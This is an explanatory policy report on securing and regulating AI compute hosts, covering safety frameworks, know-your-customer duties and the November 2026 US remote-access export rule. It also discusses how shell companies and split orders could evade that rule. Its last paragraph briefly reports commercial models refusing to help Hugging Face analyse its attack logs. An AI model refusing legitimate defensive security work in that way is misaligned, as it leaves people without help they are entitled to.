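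The frameworks are also vague, and a host can't tell what security to build from a promise to act "as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. For risk treatment, which includes protecting weights from theft, the median was 21%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with excellent security and a short document would score badly.

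California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force. It requires large developers to publish one that covers the security of unreleased weights and, as Stelling and colleagues note, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. Because developers can be fined for breaking their own commitments, the law also gives them a reason to promise less. Like Article 55, it binds the developer and leaves the host's duties to the contract between them.

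### Whether AI hosts need binding rules of their own

The best argument for binding rules is that contracts can't protect people who aren't party to them. If a thief steals the weights of a model that can find software flaws, the people attacked with it may have no connection to the host or the developer. Neither company pays for that harm, so both will tend to spend too little on preventing it. Tenants can't correct this by choosing safer hosts, because they can't see the weaknesses that SemiAnalysis found, and a liability cap of twelve months' fees gives the host little reason to look for them.

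Opponents of a second law can reply that NIS2 already prohibits much of what went wrong. It requires patching, separate administration networks and a barrier between development and production. Another law with the same requirements wouldn't help if nobody enforces the first, and 30 supervisors for 19 critical providers suggests that inspectors are scarcer than rules. Detailed technical rules would also become outdated. A rule written in 2024 might have allowed vCluster's shared servers, because the safer version wasn't yet generally available. Compliance costs also fall hardest on small hosts, which could push more customers to the three large clouds and make each failure there more damaging.

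The objections are convincing against a long technical code for every company that rents out a GPU, but much weaker against a few duties aimed at what existing law leaves vague. The law could require a host that puts several customers on shared machines to let outsiders test the barriers between them every year and to show tenants the results. It could also give the host a fixed number of days to patch a publicly known flaw in the software that separates customers. Finally, it could give the host 24 hours to warn any tenant whose credentials an intruder may have reached, even before the host knows whether the intruder took them, because replacing a key costs a tenant far less than a thief can spend with it in a night.

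RAND's higher security levels should apply only to hosts that store the weights of the most capable models. The hospital's summariser doesn't need protection from a state's best hackers, and making its host pay for that would raise the price of every letter. A regulator should be able to directly inspect the few hosts that hold such weights, because the developer may not be allowed to inspect them.

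## Rules that make hosts identify their customers

Security law protects customers from careless hosts. Separate rules, some of them only proposed, require hosts to identify their customers and, in some cases, turn them away. Governments want this because a foreign military laboratory that can't buy advanced AI chips may still be able to rent them. The obligation to establish and record a customer's identity is called a know-your-customer duty, a term from banking.

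### What a host learns from a login

A host learns from a login only that someone holds a valid credential for an account. In Case A, the thieves used a genuine Bedrock key, so even perfect records about the account's owner would have identified only the victim. Honest customers can also be hard to identify. An account may contain just an email address and a payment card, and neither shows which company owns the customer or who will use the computers.

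| What the host needs to know | Possible evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Company registration, and an identity document for the person opening the account | The company may exist only on paper |
| Ownership | The people and parent companies behind the customer | The chain may pass through a country with secret registers |
| Purpose | A stated use, compared with the pattern of activity | The customer can lie or change its plans |
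| Resale | A contract that makes resellers identify their own customers | The host depends on the reseller's honesty |

American banks already record the beneficial owners of business customers, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company. The usual threshold for ownership is 25%, and indirect stakes count. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has a 30% stake (0.6 × 0.5). Owners change, so a check at sign-up becomes outdated. Bank regulators are still adjusting how often to repeat it, as WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) shows.

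Some model developers have introduced checks voluntarily. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring API customers to provide a government identity document before using certain models. That September, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions such as China.

### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

On January 19, 2021, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators could trace the renters.

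A second order, in October 2023, extended the plan to foreign resellers and to foreign customers who train large AI models. It told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) says the order "imposed" these checks and treats it as a working precedent, but an order to propose checks is weaker evidence that they are practical.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. They would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and identify its beneficial owners. They would also have had to certify their procedures every year, require foreign resellers to run similar checks, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

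The proposal was still unfinished when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training, but left the 2021 order in place. No final version appears to have followed. The November 2026 rule doesn't revive the proposal, because it amends the export regulations, not the part of the federal code that the proposal would have changed.

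### Renting what a company can't buy

Export law treated renting chips differently from buying them. Since November 2023, a chip seller has needed a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, even if the buyer is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, restated this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the bureau had concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

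The House of Representatives tried to close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Two House members introduced another bill against the same loophole in late June 2026, which suggests that the first hadn't become law by then. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (Indo-Asian News Service, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026), which is much weaker than a duty to identify customers.

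The US Commerce Department also attached identity checks to chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, let officials consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that they should refuse. In return, exporters must identify their customers' remote users in certain countries, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Under the Federal Register text, the final recipient must also use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users.

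### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in mid-November. It is mainly a licensing rule, and the duty to identify customers follows from it because a company can't tell whether it needs a licence until it knows who owns the data centre's customers.

| Part of the rule | What it provides |
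|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips abroad, knowing that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to covered companies |
| Covered companies | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |
| Significant amount | More than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across linked ones |
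| What to find out | Direct and indirect ownership or control of customers |
| Exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
| In force | November 19, 2026 |
| Deadline for data centres already supplying covered companies | 90 days, which end on February 17, 2027 |
| Public comments | Until January 19, 2027 |

Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each, meet the threshold. This is much lower than the revoked 2023 order's reporting threshold for computing clusters, which was 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

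In American export law, "knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance, so a data centre can't protect itself by not asking.

The duty also continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre bought its GPUs for a German carmaker and later gives a covered company access to more than the threshold, the owner or operator then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. It also applies if a foreign manufacturer has built the American chips into its own servers.

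The exemption for recommender systems makes the host responsible for knowing what a customer uses the chips for, as well as who the customer is and who owns it. Suppose a Chinese-owned retailer rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand. The host needs no licence if the retailer uses them to recommend shoes to shoppers, but it does if the retailer uses them to train a language model.

The government would learn about a covered customer mainly through the licence application. A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might divert them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

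The Compute Law Blog gives the maximum civil fine under the export rules as $374,474 per violation, but the statute allows twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. For example, if H100s cost $30,000 each, 760 of them would cost $22.8 million, and the fine could reach $45.6 million. Wilful violations can also lead to prison. A data centre that was already serving covered companies faces "future export restrictions" if it misses the 90-day deadline, which could be worse than a fine for a business that needs new chips every year. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.

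The rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so a Chinese-owned company that rents GPUs in Virginia appears to fall outside it. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer. The bureau wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, which explains the narrower scope.

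### Why regulators might work through hosts

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 that the US government should require know-your-customer checks from companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI. A host can measure how much computing a customer uses and suspend access at any time, whereas a chip seller has little control over who uses a chip once it ships. Working through hosts, a government could let a foreign university rent fifty GPUs while stopping a weapons laboratory in the same country from renting ten thousand. A ban on chip sales to the whole country can't distinguish between the two. Hosts' customer records would also give officials early notice of who was training the most powerful models.

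Egan and Heim wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold, so that ordinary customers would notice little. Ansari describes their method, in which the host counts the hours that a customer uses each chip and raises a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The host can estimate the amount of computing as

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

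For example, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40% of that, it takes about 70 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the 2023 order required developers to report. A customer using 10,000 H100s would get halfway there in nearly five months. A warning at that point would give the host about five more months to ask questions before the customer reached the reporting level.

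*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes four roles for hosts. As securers, they protect models and the machines that run them. As record keepers, they document who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they check whether a customer's activity matches what the customer told them. As enforcers, they restrict or end access for customers that break the rules.

A host's role in securing its tenants' work can conflict with its role in verifying what they do. A host that encrypts a tenant's memory with confidential computing protects the work better but can't inspect it. It can still count chip-hours and measure network traffic and electricity use, so it could notice that a supposed recommender system behaves like a large training run. Enforcement means turning away a paying customer, so hosts are unlikely to enforce strictly unless a regulator checks on them.

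### A shell company, a split order and a reseller

A shell company, which exists on paper but has no real business of its own, can pass an identity check. For example, a new firm in Singapore that asks to rent 2,000 H100s may have valid registration papers, a local director and money in the bank. An ownership check might find a holding company in the British Virgin Islands and, above that, a Chinese parent. But if the real user owns no shares and just pays the firm to rent the chips, even a complete ownership chart won't show that user. The host would have to ask why a firm with no products needs 2,000 GPUs, and who supplies the money.

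A recent case from Malaysia shows why that question matters. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The report doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the law, given the bureau's old position on renting. But a host that recorded only the name "Speedmatrix" would have missed Alibaba's involvement. The November rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a covered company, directly or indirectly, so it now applies to arrangements like this one if they are large enough. Malaysia is preparing advice for its data centres.

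Splitting an order among providers is harder to catch. If T is the total processing performance that a covered company wants, the smallest number of unrelated providers that keeps each one within the limit is

T ÷ 12,000,000, rounded up

For 3,000 H100s, T is about 47.5 million, so four providers are enough, each supplying 750 chips and staying just under the threshold. All four could know exactly who the customer was and still have no reason to apply for a licence. The rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network as one system, but a host can't easily apply that test to competitors' sites it can't see.

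A customer that splits its computing across four distant sites will find it slow and difficult to train one large model, but easy to run separate copies of a finished model at each. To detect a customer running such copies, someone would have to combine the providers' records. A regulator could do this with a confidential register of large customers, which would be better than having competing hosts exchange customer lists.

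When a customer resells API access, the host may know nothing about the users, even if it has fully identified the customer. For example, if a legitimate company buys access to a model and resells it to 5,000 people through its own website, the host sees only one tenant. The 2024 proposal would have made American infrastructure providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks, but it wasn't written for companies that sell only a model's answers. The November rule won't help much either, because few of the 5,000 people will use close to 760 GPUs.

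A practical remedy is for the host to require the reseller to give each customer a separate, stable identifier. The reseller would keep the customers' names and reveal them only in an investigation. The host could then block one abusive user without cutting off the other 4,999, and could audit a sample of the identifiers to check that they belong to real people. This wouldn't work with the LLM mixers that resell stolen keys, because their operators are themselves hiding from the host.

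### How ready the checks are

Ansari rates know-your-customer checks for computing power as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. A single host can run them fairly easily, and the remaining difficulty is mostly in coordinating several hosts. Ansari gives billing and usage records the top rating, "currently deployable", because hosts already collect them.

Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic gets the top rating only where customers cooperate. It was 95% accurate in tests on ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. If one job in a hundred is AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of both training jobs and other jobs, about five of every six alarms will be false. Hosts would therefore still need to question the customers that the software flags.

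These ratings come from Ansari's review of research published between 2022 and 2026. They cover the most advanced publicly documented version of each of 20 mechanisms, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings are not based on tests of whether the mechanisms would catch a shell company.

For the later set of ratings, on controls over finished models, Ansari added a second rater, who independently scored seven of the 20 mechanisms. The two agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two, with the second rater more pessimistic both times. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but it falls to 0.53 with a method that gives no credit for near misses. Neither score means much with only seven items. Ansari concludes in the same paper that none of the mechanisms is adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that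 runs the model itself.

### Privacy, cost and models that nobody hosts

A host has to ask all its customers for identification to find out which ones are foreign. It then holds passports, ownership charts and payment records that thieves want. The intruders at Fireworks took customers' addresses and invoices, and know-your-customer files would have given them more. Requiring identification only above a high usage threshold avoids most of this problem for chip rentals, because a hospital with one GPU would never have to supply the documents. A threshold works less well for APIs, where someone can do harm with a few hundred requests. Hosts could also leave document checks to a specialist and keep only the result, though thieves would then target the specialist.

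Small providers worry about the cost because they have fewer customers across whom to spread a compliance officer's salary. The threshold helps them as well. A host with only 500 H100s can't supply 760 to anyone unless its data centre is linked to others. A small host above the threshold has a stronger objection, but it rents out equipment worth tens of millions of dollars and can reasonably spend something on finding out who uses it.

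Evasion is a more serious problem, as the split order shows. Supporters can reply that each extra shell company or provider costs money and leaves records for investigators. Ansari suggests a similar standard for hardware controls, which should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, instead of trying to make it impossible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for pausing dangerous training runs. The system would combine know-your-customer checks with a chip registry and checks on where chips are after they are sold, so a false name alone wouldn't be enough to evade it.

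These rules don't cover a person who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, because no host is involved. Running a model this way has legitimate uses. For example, it let Hugging Face analyse its attack logs when commercial models refused. Training a leading model from scratch still takes thousands of chips, so identity checks on large rentals can affect who builds the next open model.
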